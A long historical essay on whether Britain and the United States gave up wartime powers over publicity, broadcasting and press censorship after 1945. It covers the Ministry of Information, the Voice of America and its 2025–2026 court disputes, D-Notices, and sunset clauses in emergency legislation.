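The United States kept more of its wartime publicity abroad than at home. Before the war, private companies owned every American shortwave station. By 1945 the Voice of America (VOA), which the Office of War Information ran for most of the war, was broadcasting in 40 languages. The State Department took over VOA that year, and about half of its language services ended. Arabic broadcasts, for example, stopped in 1945 and did not resume until January 1950, with half an hour of programming.

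Congress gave the programme a permanent legal basis in January 1948 through the Smith-Mundt Act. Its sponsors, Senator H. Alexander Smith and Representative Karl Mundt, were Republicans, and their party had led the attacks on OWI five years earlier. Soviet propaganda had since made Congress more willing to support government information work. But Congress remained somewhat suspicious of it, and told the Secretary of State to reduce it wherever private media were doing the job adequately.

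Two years later, Truman's government tied the programme directly to planning for another war. The National Security Council, the President's committee on defence and foreign policy, made the link in NSC 59/1, a secret policy paper of 9 March 1950 that the State Department later published in *The Intelligence Community, 1950–1955*. The council described peacetime foreign information work as "the essential nucleus for psychological warfare" in an emergency and the first stages of a war. It ordered the State Department to set up a planning staff with members from the Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency. In wartime, the military would control the work in theatres of operations and the State Department elsewhere. Roosevelt had given theatre commanders similar control in 1943.

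NSC 59/1 is the clearest American evidence for the sceptics' view. Within five years of closing the Office of War Information, the government was treating part of that office's work as something to expand quickly in the next war. The paper also required plans to co-ordinate psychological warfare with censorship and domestic information. But it described only the foreign programme as an existing organisation that was ready to grow.

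The Voice of America (VOA) moved to the new United States Information Agency in 1953. Congress later tried to protect VOA's journalism from the government that funded it. A 1976 charter required VOA news to be accurate, objective and comprehensive, and a 1994 Act barred officials from interfering in editorial decisions.

### Could the government broadcast to Americans?

The Smith-Mundt Act of 1948 authorised information work for audiences abroad and let American journalists and members of Congress examine the material on request. Many accounts describe the original law as a ban on domestic propaganda, but Congress added an explicit ban on distribution within the United States only in 1972. In 1985 Congress tightened the ban and forbade the information agency to spend money on influencing American opinion.

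Congress relaxed these rules in the Smith-Mundt Modernization Act of 2012, which took effect in July 2013. Supporters argued that the internet had made the ban unworkable and that Americans should be able to see what their government was telling foreigners. The agencies may now supply programmes to domestic broadcasters and others on request, but Congress kept the rule against spending money to influence opinion at home. Critics feared that the government would evade that rule, since programmes made to persuade foreigners could be supplied to Americans as information.

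The relaxation weakened a safeguard but did not create a new OWI, and no emergency comparable to the Second World War prompted it. Congress had built up the limit over decades, and it was relaxed largely because technology had made it awkward to keep. The ratchet theory does little to explain this change because it focuses on crises.

### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

VOA has since faced a more basic dispute over who controls it and whether it should operate. On 14 March 2025, President Donald Trump ordered cuts to its parent, the U.S. Agency for Global Media. Kari Lake, a former television news anchor he had installed there, shut down most of VOA's operations and put nearly all its staff on leave.

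Courts have repeatedly ruled against the government, with limited practical effect. On 7 March 2026, Judge Royce Lamberth held that Kari Lake had run the US Agency for Global Media unlawfully, which voided the layoffs she had made (Axios, *Judge rules Kari Lake's tenure leading USAGM was invalid*, 2026). Ten days later he ordered 1,042 employees back to work and called the effort to dismantle Voice of America "arbitrary and capricious" (Michigan Public, 2026). An appeals court halted their return on 31 March (Cronkite News, 2026).

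*Timeline of the VOA shutdown*, from the campaign site Save VOA, covers what happened next. In September the State Department's inspector general found that the agency could not show it had properly weighed the costs and benefits of its cuts. Meanwhile, Lamberth was pressing the government to say how much it had spent of the $653 million Congress had appropriated for the year. In October the government argued that parts of the lawsuits no longer mattered because the agency had changed its policies and operations. VOA was then broadcasting in eight languages, not including English.

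| Date | Languages broadcast by VOA |
|---|---|
| Before 1942 | None |
| End of the Second World War | 40 |
| After the cuts of 1945 | About half the wartime services |
| Early March 2025 | 49 |
| October 2026 | 8 |

On 10 November 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that officials had illegally fired Voice of America's director, Michael Abramowitz. The judges held that only an independent, bipartisan board could approve his removal, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Trump administration illegally fired Voice of America director, federal appeals court rules* (2026). The committee, which had filed briefs supporting the broadcasters, reported that officials justified trying to dismantle them by citing disagreements with their content.

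These events count against a strict version of the ratchet theory. After eighty years, an administration cut a successor body far below its wartime size, mostly within days. But the resistance came from where the theory predicts, with employees going to court, press groups supporting them, and Congress continuing to provide money.

But the cuts did not give back power in the sense that mattered in 1945, because a government that shuts down a broadcaster over programmes it dislikes is controlling opinion. If it succeeded in choosing the director and directing the news, it would also gain an official voice that Congress had tried to keep at a distance from politicians. The size of a successor body is therefore a poor guide to its danger, since a small broadcaster under political control could be worse for public debate than a large independent one.

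### Is publicity the same power?

Defenders of the 1945 settlement reply that the sceptics are wrong to count publicity offices as evidence that wartime powers survived, because such offices add to public debate without censoring anyone else. Most of the agencies that openly succeeded the wartime ones did only publicity work.

| Wartime function | Open successor in Britain | Open successor in the United States |
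|---|---|---|
| Issuing official news | Departmental press offices | Departments and agencies |
| Promoting messages at home | COI, on behalf of departments | Departments and agencies, with no central office |
| Promoting messages abroad | Foreign Office, with COI production | State Department, then the United States Information Agency |
| Censoring publication | D-Notices, which were advisory | None |
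| Inspecting mail and cables | No general system | No general system |

The one entry for press censorship, the D-Notice system, is older than either ministry. Since 1912, a British committee of officials and press representatives has issued these notices, which ask editors not to publish certain defence information. They have no legal force, although an editor who ignores one may still break official secrets laws. Wartime censors took over this work, and the committee resumed it after the war, with Rear-Admiral George Thomson, formerly the MOI's chief press censor, as its secretary from 1945. The notices continue today under another name.

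A ratchet theorist could cite Thomson's appointment as an example of trained staff carrying wartime habits into peace. But Britain had returned to an advisory arrangement that existed before both world wars, so the survival of D-Notices does not show that the Second World War left the government with a new power. If 1938 is the baseline, the COI was clearly new, unlike the advisory system.

The distinction between publicity and censorship holds in ordinary times. The COI could not stop a newspaper from printing anything. The distinction is less reassuring about a future emergency, because an organisation that already has writers, transmitters and audiences can expand faster than one starting from nothing. The National Security Council valued the American programme for this reason. Covert work, which the table leaves out, could also change this assessment.

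### Objections to ratchet arguments

The law professors Posner and Vermeule challenged this kind of argument in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), written after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They disputed the claim that each emergency leaves the American executive permanently stronger. In their view, the theory does not identify a mechanism that would let powers rise but prevent them from falling. They also found its assumptions about the people who consent to the changes implausible, since anyone who expected emergency powers to become permanent would have a reason to refuse them.

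The objection about mechanism is only partly convincing for information agencies. The regional offices that changed their letterhead and the officials who wanted to continue are a mechanism of sorts. But a ratchet also needs something that prevents reversal, and that is hard to find here. Britain closed the Central Office of Information, and the American government cut Voice of America in 1945 and again in 2025. The wartime organisations created inertia, but a determined government could overcome it.

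Posner and Vermeule also argue that long-term changes in technology and population explain the growth of executive power better than repeated emergencies do. This is a more serious problem for the sceptics. In Britain, the Post Office and the Empire Marketing Board, which promoted trade within the empire, were already experimenting with public relations in the 1930s. Radio and film would have given any government new ways to address the public. Attlee's ministers also had a large programme of social legislation to explain, and VOA's recovery after 1945 owed much to the Cold War. Ordinary growth cannot easily explain the almost elevenfold rise in British spending on information staff, but the figure does not show how much of the rise was due to the war.

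Even a genuine ratchet may do some good. *Emergencies and Political Change*, Posner and Vermeule's 2004 reply to the legal scholar Mark Tushnet, credits emergencies with social security, votes for women and the end of American slavery. Tushnet had stressed the risk that politicians use the disruption of a crisis to pass measures the public would otherwise reject. Posner and Vermeule argue that crises can also break up an unjust or harmful status quo. By their argument, the COI's origin in a wartime ministry is no reason to condemn its road-safety films. They add that whether politicians use such opportunities well depends on their motives, and they see no reason to think those motives are worse in an emergency than at other times. That is little comfort with an information service, because it passes intact to the next government, whatever that government's motives are.

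## The view that there was little opinion control to give back

Some of the men who ran the wartime agencies denied that the agencies had much control over opinion, though both defenders and critics of the 1945 settlement assume they did. If these men were right, the offices that Britain and the United States closed mostly distributed news, bought advertising and advised editors, and closing them is weak evidence that either government gave up control over opinion.

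Cyril Radcliffe, a barrister who became the MOI's Director General in 1941, made the most detailed case for this view. In 1945 he wrote *Information and Propaganda*, an account of the ministry's work intended partly as a guide for anyone who might have to create another. It remained unpublished, but the MOI Digital website now carries it chapter by chapter.

### "Efficiency, but not power"

In his closing chapter, *A Ministry of Information* (on MOI Digital), Radcliffe blamed many of the ministry's early troubles on its planners, who had expected bombing to wreck ordinary communications and never settled whether the ministry should replace the press and broadcasters or supplement them. Radcliffe thought it should only supplement them, and wrote that a ministry of information in a democracy "should seek efficiency, but not power".

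Radcliffe argued that officials went wrong when they took totalitarian states as a model. A propaganda agency in such a state aims to dominate citizens' minds, so it succeeds by controlling as many instruments as possible and making them all carry the same message. He understood why this appealed to advertising men, who ran commercial campaigns in much the same way. He had no objection to such methods when the aim was to get people to eat potatoes or burn less coal.

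He thought the same methods would be disastrous on political questions. A government that could impose its views on newspapers would praise free criticism while preventing any that inconvenienced it. He considered this a real danger in Britain, because wartime governments easily confused their own convenience with the public good, and newspapers did too little to defend their independence. He believed the ministry's duty was to make the facts available and let others form opinions.

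Radcliffe did not apply this as an absolute rule. He was glad the ministry had left the theatre alone, but called that a practical judgment. British theatre was mainly entertainment, and he might have taken a different view if it had been a place of debate.

Good intentions are also a poor guide to what a ministry will do. In October 1939 the first minister, Hugh Macmillan, told the War Cabinet, "I have no intention of conducting a propaganda campaign in Great Britain." Beckley (2012), in *A Crisis of Identity*, contrasts this with the ministry's founding purpose of issuing national propaganda. The ministry went on to run many campaigns at home. Radcliffe's principle therefore needs support from evidence of what the MOI could and could not do.

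His evidence is strong on official news. Each government department decided what to announce about its own work, when, and in what words, and the MOI passed the announcements on. According to *News*, another chapter on MOI Digital, Radcliffe compared the ministry to a pump without a handle. In 1941 the ministry asked the War Cabinet to let it correct other departments' news or stop holding it responsible for that news, but the War Cabinet left the decisions with the departments. From then on the ministry also generally refused to correct newspapers whose tone ministers disliked.

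The ministry had more power over paid publicity because it controlled the budgets. A department that wanted a national campaign normally had to work it out with the MOI, which then asked the Treasury for the money. In *Centralised Publicity* on MOI Digital, Radcliffe wrote that the ministry rejected or cut a substantial number of these proposals. But the Ministry of Food and the National Savings movement ran their own campaigns. The government had no legal right to newspaper space and paid commercial rates for it.

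But buying so much advertising gave officials influence over the firms that produced it. As Radcliffe understood it, an agency's right to keep staff out of the armed forces depended on how much government work it did. He was uneasy about this patronage, and the ministry handed the choice of agencies to a committee of large advertisers and, later, press representatives.

### The BBC's promise to obey

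The BBC is a harder test of Radcliffe's view, because the government removed most of its board and then got it to promise to follow orders. In peacetime a board of governors was responsible for its programmes. As Radcliffe explained in *Relations with the B.B.C* on MOI Digital, ministers expected bombing to leave radio as the only national means of communication, and they thought a full board unsuited to such a crisis. When war came, they dismissed the governors or got them to resign, keeping only the chairman, Sir Allan Powell, who then ran the BBC with the director general, Frederick Ogilvie.

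During 1940, the BBC's chairman promised in a letter to the Minister of Information, Duff Cooper, that the BBC would accept the minister's directions in all matters relating to the war effort. Cooper used this power occasionally. In the most extreme case Radcliffe could recall, Cooper forced the BBC to accept a speaker it did not want, with a script it thought might be libellous. The War Cabinet still considered the BBC too detached from the war effort, and around the end of the year the government appointed two advisers to convey its wishes to the BBC.

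Cooper then weakened his own position, probably unintentionally. In about April or May 1941 he restored the full board, apparently because MPs were criticising the programmes. Radcliffe pointed out that governors paid £1,000 a year each would expect to decide the BBC's main policies. The change therefore confirmed the BBC's independence at a time when ministers wanted more control.

A few weeks later, in June 1941, Churchill tried to settle what the ministry was for in a War Cabinet paper, W.P. (41) 149. According to Radcliffe, the paper made the MOI responsible "without qualification" for editing and issuing the BBC's news bulletins.

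The ministry never directed the BBC's news bulletins. A large staff of editors and sub-editors worked continuously through the incoming news to produce them, and the ministry had nobody doing similar work. To direct the bulletins with any authority, it would have had to build a second BBC newsroom, which Radcliffe thought would probably do the job no better. He also did not think written instructions could replace such a staff, because he regarded them as editing at a distance, which might work for pure propaganda but not for a fair account of the day's events.

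So the plan failed at least partly because it needed too many people, but ministers' attitudes also mattered. Bracken, Cooper's successor, left the BBC's service for British listeners to the governors, though he occasionally spoke to the BBC's senior officials. When MPs complained about a bulletin, he told them that the BBC was responsible for it.

Radcliffe concluded that for most of its life the ministry had little control over the BBC. That seems a fair description of what happened from 1942, but nobody had revoked the promise of 1940 when he wrote, so another minister like Cooper could have used it again. The BBC also had a financial tie to the ministry. As foreign broadcasting grew, the BBC's annual cost rose to between £8 million and £9 million, while listeners' licences brought in £4 million to £5 million. From 1940 the Treasury met the cost with a grant that the MOI recommended. Radcliffe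 insisted that the ministry's supervision was strictly financial, but the BBC had good reason to stay on friendly terms with it.

Broadcasts to Germany and the countries it occupied were a large exception to the BBC's independence. The governors agreed to give the Political Warfare Executive absolute control over the content of these programmes. One of the two advisers, Kirkpatrick, from the Foreign Office, became the BBC's controller of European services and acted as the executive's agent. The executive also ran "black" stations, which broadcast from Britain without the government admitting that they were British.

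The executive gave up control of these BBC services country by country, ending its instructions for broadcasts to each one as Allied armies freed it in 1944 and 1945. Radcliffe recalled that it did so without objecting. The MOI then claimed only a "special interest" in the service. This is a better example of a government returning a power than the closure of the MOI, because the executive had real control to return. The power was also easy to give up, since the listeners were foreigners with no votes in Britain.

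### A news story in the British system

In *Censorship* on MOI Digital, Radcliffe wrote that no Defence Regulation in operation ever allowed the government to prohibit the home press from publishing a news item or to demand a newspaper's copy before publication.

The system worked through Defence Notices, or D-Notices, which in wartime listed the subjects on which editors should consult the censors. The first list was so long that Radcliffe said it covered "most activities known to man", but officials and press representatives agreed on a revised version before the end of 1939. An editor with a story on one of these subjects could send it to the ministry, where a censor struck out anything that might help the enemy and returned the rest with an official stamp.

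Editors had a reason to submit stories for the stamp. Under Defence Regulation 3, the government could prosecute a newspaper that published information likely to be of substantial use to the enemy, but a stamped story was safe. Radcliffe counted no more than half a dozen prosecutions of newspapers during the war, though. According to Papers Past's *Censorship Ended*, a London report of September 1945, the censors handled 665,560 submissions containing 183 million words, or about 300 submissions a day over six years, averaging 275 words each.

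Once the system had settled, the censors were supposed to remove facts and leave opinions alone. They refused to cut a true story merely because it might depress the British public or give German broadcasters material. On questions of military security, however, the armed services made the final decision.

Minutes of two confidential meetings, where the speakers were not trying to reassure the public, support Radcliffe's claim that he could not give orders to editors. Both sets of minutes are in History Commons, a collection of official papers. At one wartime meeting, Radcliffe said he would not stop a particular statement from appearing, because nobody would submit it to him first. The chairman could not see why a member of the public might face prosecution for spreading alarm and despondency when a newspaper would not. At the other meeting, an officer described the Chief Press Censor as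 powerless if the press did not consult him.

News that British troops had landed in France led to the police raids of September 1939. In *Chaos and Censorship in the Second World War*, Irving (2014) traces hour by hour how the early system handled this news and then broke down. A notice had covered the subject since the first landings on 4 September. At midday on 11 September, an official broadcast in Paris wrongly announced that British troops were attacking the Germans, and news agencies spread the claim around the world. The MOI decided that keeping the landings secret no longer had any military value and asked the War Office to release the news.

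The War Office agreed at 9 p.m., and the journalists in the ministry's press room heard at 9.40. Many submitted drafts they had already written from the agency reports, including the false claim about fighting. The censors had orders to allow only the bare fact of the landings, so they passed these drafts back to the War Office. This alarmed Leslie Hore-Belisha, the Secretary of State for War, who restored the ban at 11.30. The ministry now had to ask editors to remove a story it had just told them they could print. The ministry was confident they would comply, but a Home Office official was not and sent in the police. The War Office lifted the ban again at 2.55 a.m.

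Until 11.30 the system worked much as Radcliffe described it, with journalists submitting their copy and censors checking it. Then a minister stopped trusting the system, and the lack of a censorship law did not protect the newspapers. At 1.45 a.m. Francis Williams, editor of the *Daily Herald*, learned that police had taken control of his office. He later joined the MOI, where Radcliffe valued his knowledge of newspapers.

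### Where the censors went further

Reporters who sent news abroad had to submit it to the censors, who checked all outgoing cables. In early 1942 some of these reporters, mainly Australians, sent home dispatches that the government considered inaccurate and insulting. One or two portrayed the British as indifferent to the danger Japan posed to Australia. The dispatches contained no military secrets, so the censors could not stop them under the existing rules. Under pressure from the Foreign Office and the Dominions Office, the ministry told Parliament that it would now stop messages likely to cause grave disharmony with Allied or friendly countries.

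Radcliffe openly called this political censorship. He had wanted to use it only in outrageous cases, but the Foreign Office wanted to stop reporters from covering whole subjects, such as the Allies' dealings with Admiral Darlan's regime in French North Africa. "Unfortunately powers, like fires, are easier to start than to control," he wrote. In April 1944 Bracken told the Foreign Secretary that the ministry would stop using the power. The Foreign Office never formally accepted the decision, and Radcliffe could not recall any public announcement of it.

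This episode weakens the claim that there was nothing to give back, although the power never applied to newspapers in Britain. Officials abandoned the power during the war because they had found it unworkable and harmful.

The ministry made gentler requests of the home press. In Private and Confidential Letters, it asked editors not to publish certain items on grounds of public advantage, though most fell outside the censors' ordinary authority. Radcliffe said that editors were "very faithful" in following the letters, and that the ministry refused far more requests to issue them than it granted. The ministry also sent editors background facts they could not publish, hoping to steer coverage. Radcliffe thought this less effective because it was meant to get editors to write something rather than leave something out.

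### Price and the American codes

American editors did more of the judging themselves. Through separate codes for newspapers and radio stations, Price's office asked editors to leave out subjects such as troop movements, ship sinkings and war production unless an appropriate authority had released the information. The office dealt with more than 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weekly or twice-weekly papers and 925 radio stations, according to McDaniel, yet this work took less than one per cent of its budget and staff.

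The revised codes in Summers (1942), *Wartime Censorship of Press and Radio*, restricted weather news more tightly on radio than in print. If a tornado had struck a Kansas town in July 1942, a Kansas newspaper could have reported it, but a New York paper would have needed clearance from Price's office. No radio station could have mentioned it without permission, except in emergency warnings released by the Weather Bureau. Enemy submarines could hear a broadcast at once, and reports from a few places in the West would help them predict weather on the Atlantic coast. The rules also covered the sports pages, where an editor could print "Wet Grounds" but was not supposed to mention rain.

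Price gave his reasons to newspaper editors in April 1942. Once a newspaper printed a fact, he argued, it would be hard to keep off the radio, and once broadcast it would be known abroad. Opening letters and checking cables would then be largely pointless. The best place to stop a secret was therefore the newsroom, where only editors could do so reliably. He also thought that editors needed common rules, because those who held back a story would resent seeing it in a rival paper.

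Price warned the editors that some Americans wanted compulsory censorship and that the voluntary system was being tested. The pressure for compulsory control was greater on radio. Lowell Mellett, a senior government information official, had said that radio "by its very nature" required definite control. Price left the station owners in charge and made them responsible for everything they broadcast. In May 1942 he told them that it would also be a tragedy if they censored themselves so heavily that radio stopped informing the public.

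Leaving the stations in private hands made the controls easier to end. Price could end his office's control of their news just by withdrawing the code. If the government had taken over the stations, it would have had to return them to their owners after the war, and the officials running them might have found reasons to stay.

General George Patton's slapping of a soldier shows both the restraint of Price's office and its limits. Patton slapped the man, who was suffering from "nerves", in a field hospital in Sicily in August 1943, but Americans did not read about it for some months. General Eisenhower later wrote that nobody had tried to suppress the news. But Theodore Koop, Price's assistant director, said that military authorities tried to suppress it even after it had reached the United States. According to McDaniel, the Office of Censorship declined to rule against publication, and newspapers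 printed the story. Price's office had followed its own test, since the story contained nothing of obvious military use to the enemy. But the office could only let through news that had already got past the armed forces.

### How far to trust the witnesses

Radcliffe was judging his own work. Wilkinson, a historian of the D-Notice system, records that Radcliffe had been Chief Press Censor before becoming controller of the whole press and censorship division in December 1940. Radcliffe admitted that his impressions were probably often inaccurate. His account is more credible because he recorded several failures, including the political censorship, and because he was advising future officials rather than defending himself in public.

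Radcliffe had been less candid on the radio. In a January 1941 BBC talk, *A Censor's Life Is Not a Happy One*, he told listeners that British censorship was "not the dictators' censorship" and that nobody in the country had the job of hiding facts merely because they were awkward for the government. The talk was itself official persuasion. Little more than a year later, his ministry was stopping dispatches because they might offend allies.

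The government also benefited from looking restrained. The historian Casey notes in *'Persuasion Not Coercion'* that British propagandists often contrasted Nazi efficiency with their own country's habit of muddling through. Ministers would have undermined that message by using their powers ruthlessly. Officials therefore had a motive to exaggerate their restraint, but also to practise it.

Price had similar interests. He told McDaniel that his office had no public relations staff, but McDaniel found that it had issued press releases almost daily. Many were copies of Price's speeches, and McDaniel thought the releases were clearly meant to answer critics. McDaniel relied heavily on Price's letters because most of the office's records were closed. The press also had some reason to praise a system that left editors in charge, and in 1944 Price received a special Pulitzer Prize for the codes.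 The citation also deplored the Army's and Navy's "unreasonable suppression" of news.

Other journalists had doubted voluntary censorship itself. Before Price's office existed, a *Fortune* article that Summers reprints argued that voluntary censorship only looked like the freest system. It said that editors had to guess what officials wanted, and that those who co-operated often lost stories to those who did not. *Fortune* considered indirect pressure the worst part and said the British excelled at it. Radcliffe partly agreed, warning that the forms of pressure on newspapers were "many and often insidious".

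The 2026 history of the MOI edited by Simon Eliot and Henry Irving is a useful check on Radcliffe's account because its contributors worked from the ministry's own papers. As described in Military History Matters, the history supports much of what Radcliffe wrote about the ministry's weakness. Departments fought over who should control the news, and when Hitler's deputy Rudolf Hess landed in Scotland in 1941, their quarrels encouraged rumours. But the history casts doubt on Radcliffe's memory of early relations with the BBC as friendly negotiation under Sir John Reith, because Reith suggested that the government take over the BBC entirely.

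The ministry also had less need to control other people's newspapers and programmes because it produced so much material itself. In a 2019 lecture, Simon Eliot said that the ministry's official war books had sold more than 23 million copies by March 1944, and that it organised over 160,000 public meetings from 1940 to the end of the war. Radcliffe would have seen this as supplying information, and much of it fits that description, because people knew who had published the books and audiences at the meetings could ask questions.

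Feature films fit this view less well. The MOI helped to finance some and got actors released from the forces for others. It put money into Laurence Olivier's *Henry V* (1944), for example, which it hoped would raise morale after the Normandy landings. Military History Matters notes that very few people who saw such films knew of the ministry's part in them. Radcliffe acknowledged the ministry's "considerable influence" on film, but his argument was mainly about governments that force their views on the press. Filmgoers who did not know that the government had helped to pay for a film could not take that into account when judging its message. This kind of influence needed no emergency law, so a later government could use it again without asking Parliament for new powers.

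## The view that the legal terms of the grant decide

A government needs a law to open private letters or take over a telegraph company. According to a fourth view of the wartime record, the terms of such laws decided what happened to the powers after the war. A power stays temporary, on this view, if the law sets an end date, requires the legislature to vote on renewal, and has someone other than the people using the power judge whether it is still necessary. Without these terms, the power will probably outlast the emergency, whatever ministers promise.

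### Rossiter's criteria and Ackerman's rising majorities

The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter set out conditions of this kind in his book *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), a study of how democracies had governed in crises. His thesis, according to the Washington University Law Quarterly's *Book Reviews*, was that every democracy must have some way of taking strong measures in a crisis. But the blog post *Is America at Risk of "Constitutional Dictatorship"?* (2018) reproduces a passage in which he called constitutional dictatorship "a dangerous thing" and wrote that people must always fear its declaration.

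A reviewer in *Book Reviews and Notices* counted eleven axioms in the book for starting, running and ending emergency rule. Under these axioms, the people who will hold the powers should not decide whether to create them or when the crisis is over. The government should make specific provision for ending emergency rule before it begins. No emergency measure should be permanent, and the country should afterwards return as fully as possible to its earlier condition.

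The Roman Republic came close to meeting these conditions. In *The Emergency Constitution*, the Yale law professor Ackerman (2004) explains that Rome's two consuls could appoint a dictator in a crisis but could not appoint themselves. The dictator depended on the Senate for money and had to leave office within six months, and the term could not be renewed. Rome had about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and none broke the six-month rule.

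Ackerman thought the Roman system would not work today, because modern countries rely on career politicians and would be unlikely to replace a leader like Churchill just when they needed him. He proposed instead that the executive could act alone for a week or two, after which a simple majority of the legislature could continue the emergency for two or three months. Extending it further would take 60 per cent of the votes, then 70, then 80, with a new vote every two months. In a shorter version for The American Prospect, he wrote that he was not committed to the exact figures.

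Suppose a chamber has 100 members, all of whom vote, and support for the emergency falls slowly:

| Time since the emergency began | Votes needed | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 51 | 95 | Continues |
| About 2½ months | 60 | 88 | Continues |
| About 4½ months | 70 | 82 | Continues |
| About 6½ months | 80 | 79 | Ends |

The emergency ends although almost four-fifths of the members still support it. Ackerman's own example ends with the same vote, 79 to 21. He wanted ever smaller minorities to be able to stop the emergency, because the majority party could otherwise use it to win elections. He also expected a president who would soon need the opposition's votes to use the powers more cautiously.

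Ackerman recognised that his rule would give the government a strong reason to hide anything that might lose it votes. He therefore wanted opposition parties to hold most of the seats on the oversight committees, which would have immediate access to all documents. He was writing about terrorism and detention, but the problem would be worse with a power over news, because a government could use that power to influence the vote on renewing it.

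Other lawyers disliked the approach. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, criticised talk of setting the Constitution aside to save it. Ackerman himself admitted that officials might exploit an elaborate emergency system to declare too many emergencies.

### Britain's yearly renewal

Britain's main emergency law met some of Rossiter's conditions. Parliament passed it on 24 August 1939, ten days before the war. The UK Parliament's *Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1939* (1939) let the government make any Defence Regulations it thought necessary for public safety, the defence of the country or the conduct of a war. The regulations could override other Acts of Parliament. But under section 11, reprinted in the Hong Kong Government Gazette's *Emergency Powers (Defence) Act, 1939*, the Act would expire unless both Houses asked the King to continue it for another year.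 The government could also end it sooner by declaring the emergency over.

MPs argued about the time limit on the night the bill passed. Hansard (1939) records that Geoffrey Mander, who later called for the MOI's closure, wanted the Act to last for two months, or for the duration of any war that began in that time. The Home Secretary, Sir Samuel Hoare, refused, saying he could not imagine the Commons letting any government keep such a law after the emergency ended. He said he had included the time limit because MPs had asked him to mark the measure as temporary.

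Mander wanted more scrutiny, but his amendment would have produced less than Hoare's version, which required ministers to return to Parliament regularly. War began well within the two-month period in Mander's amendment, so ministers would have kept the powers until the war ended without asking Parliament again.

A second Act in 1940 extended the first to two years (Hansard 1941), and the two Houses renewed it every summer from 1941 to 1944. In July 1942 the minister Osbert Peake told the Commons that he did not think any member would "require or welcome a long explanation" of the renewal motion, and the House agreed to it without debate (Hansard 1942). This supports the objection that legislatures renew emergency powers by habit. But the emergency was clearly not over in July 1942, and a motion that passed without opposition would have met even Ackerman's 80 per cent rule.

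The form of the vote also discouraged opposition. According to Hansard (1944), the 1944 motion was meant to continue "all the emergency legislation" that the government had made through Defence Regulations. An MP who objected only to the rules on the press had to vote for them or vote to end the controls on supplies and much else.

By 1945 ministers were preparing for the emergency Acts to expire. A confidential draft bill, *Emergency Laws (Transitional Provisions)* (1945), would keep some Defence Regulations in force for a limited period after the Acts ended and make the provisions of others permanent. The bill's long title mentions requisitioned goods and government auditing but not the press, so it doesn't show whether the government meant to keep any press regulations.

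The approaching deadline meant that ministers had to decide which regulations they wanted and ask Parliament for them. But a sunset clause ends only the law that contains it, and a legislature can move the contents into another law first. In 2017, according to Temple University's *Permanent Emergency*, the French Parliament wrote several emergency powers, including the power to close places of worship, into permanent law just before the emergency expired.

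### American powers with and without an end

The American law on censoring foreign mail and cables had a vaguer limit than the British Act. Section 303 of the First War Powers Act applied "during the present war", whenever the President thought public safety demanded it, so the President both used the power and judged whether it was necessary. Congress set a firmer limit for the first two parts of the Act, which would end six months after the war at the latest, but this did not cover Section 303, which was in the third part.

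A war can continue in law long after the fighting stops. According to a statement from the Truman Library (1947), President Truman was still asking the Attorney General to study how to declare the war over in July 1947, almost two years after Japan's surrender. Congress repealed section 303, the censorship power, that month. Truman's censors had stopped work in August 1945, but for the next 23 months he could lawfully have ordered them to start again.

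Radio and telegraph wires are a closer comparison, because Congress gave presidents similar powers over both on different terms. In July 1918 it passed a resolution letting President Wilson take over the telegraph, telephone, cable and radio systems, but only until the peace treaty took effect. Two weeks later Wilson took control of every telegraph and telephone system in the country. *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941), from the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce, reprints the resolution and notes that it was no longer in force.

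Congress gave the President a standing power over radio in the Communications Act of 1934. Section 606, as it now appears in the U.S. Code, lets him close radio stations or put them under government control once he proclaims a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency. He may also suspend the rules for stations "for such time as he may see fit". The President therefore decides both when to start using the power and when to stop, an arrangement Rossiter warned against.

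In December 1941, three days after Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt issued an order on the use and control of radio stations. He had no such authority over wires because the 1918 power had lapsed, so Congress had to pass a new law. The House committee supported it on 18 December and stressed that no agency planned to take over communications in general and that the committee did not favour government ownership. The law took effect on 26 January 1942, seven weeks after the attack. The 1918 end date was therefore effective, since the government had to make its case again in public, though this caused a short delay.

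Congress had granted the wire power for a single war in 1918, but in 1942 it added the power to section 606, where it remains available for later wars. The time limit applies to each use of the power, not to the power itself. The President must give up control within six months of the end of the war or threat of war, and Congress may end that control sooner. The ratchet theory predicts this kind of change, and the lapse of the 1918 power did not prevent it.

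In February 1947 Truman reviewed the remaining emergency laws and recommended repealing 24 temporary statutes but keeping 36 permanent ones "for possible use during future emergencies" (Truman Library, 1947). Many of these dated from the First World War or earlier. He told departments to stop using them by 15 March.

Congress took the same approach to section 606. Its resolution *To terminate certain emergency and war powers* (1947), which repealed section 303, declared the war and the emergencies of 1939 and 1941 over for the purposes of section 606. This suspended the section's powers without repealing them. In 1951 Congress widened the radio power to cover other devices that could help an enemy navigate.

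The Espionage Act of 1917 had no end date. Truman's list of laws to keep included its part on controlling ships in American ports. The Act's better-known provisions, against spying and against obstructing the armed forces in wartime, also remain law.

### Did the limits make a difference?

| Power | Limit in the law | What happened to the law |
|---|---|---|
| British Defence Regulations, 1939 | One year at a time after 1941, with renewal by both Houses | Ministers prepared for expiry in 1945 but planned to keep some regulations |
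| US control of wires and radio, 1918 | Until the peace treaty took effect | It had lapsed by 1941 |
| US censorship of foreign mail and cables, 1941 | "During the present war" | Congress repealed it in July 1947 |
| US control of wires, 1942 | Each use must end within six months of the war or threat of war | It is still in force |
| US control of radio, 1934 | None | It is still in force |
| Espionage Act, 1917 | None | Most of it is still in force |

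The laws that Congress wrote for a single war are no longer in force, while the standing ones remain. This fits the view that the legal terms decide whether a power survives, but it is partly true by definition, since a law with an end date ends unless someone extends it. A harder test is whether governments stopped using the time-limited powers sooner than the standing ones.

The evidence on this is thin. Truman ended the censorship of mail and cables long before the law required it. He did not revoke Roosevelt's order on radio stations until 24 February 1947, about eighteen months after the censors stopped work. The gap is in the direction the theory predicts. But an order can remain legally in force after officials stop using it, and the voluntary radio code had ended long before.

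There are also too few cases to separate the effect of an end date from the reasons for including one. Legislators may set end dates for the powers they most distrust, and the same distrust would lead them to end those powers anyway. The House committee's 1941 report is slight evidence against this explanation. The committee said it was following other recent statutes, such as the law on lending arms to the Allies, when it let Congress end the wire power early. If such clauses were customary at the time, distrust of this particular power explains less about why the clause was included.

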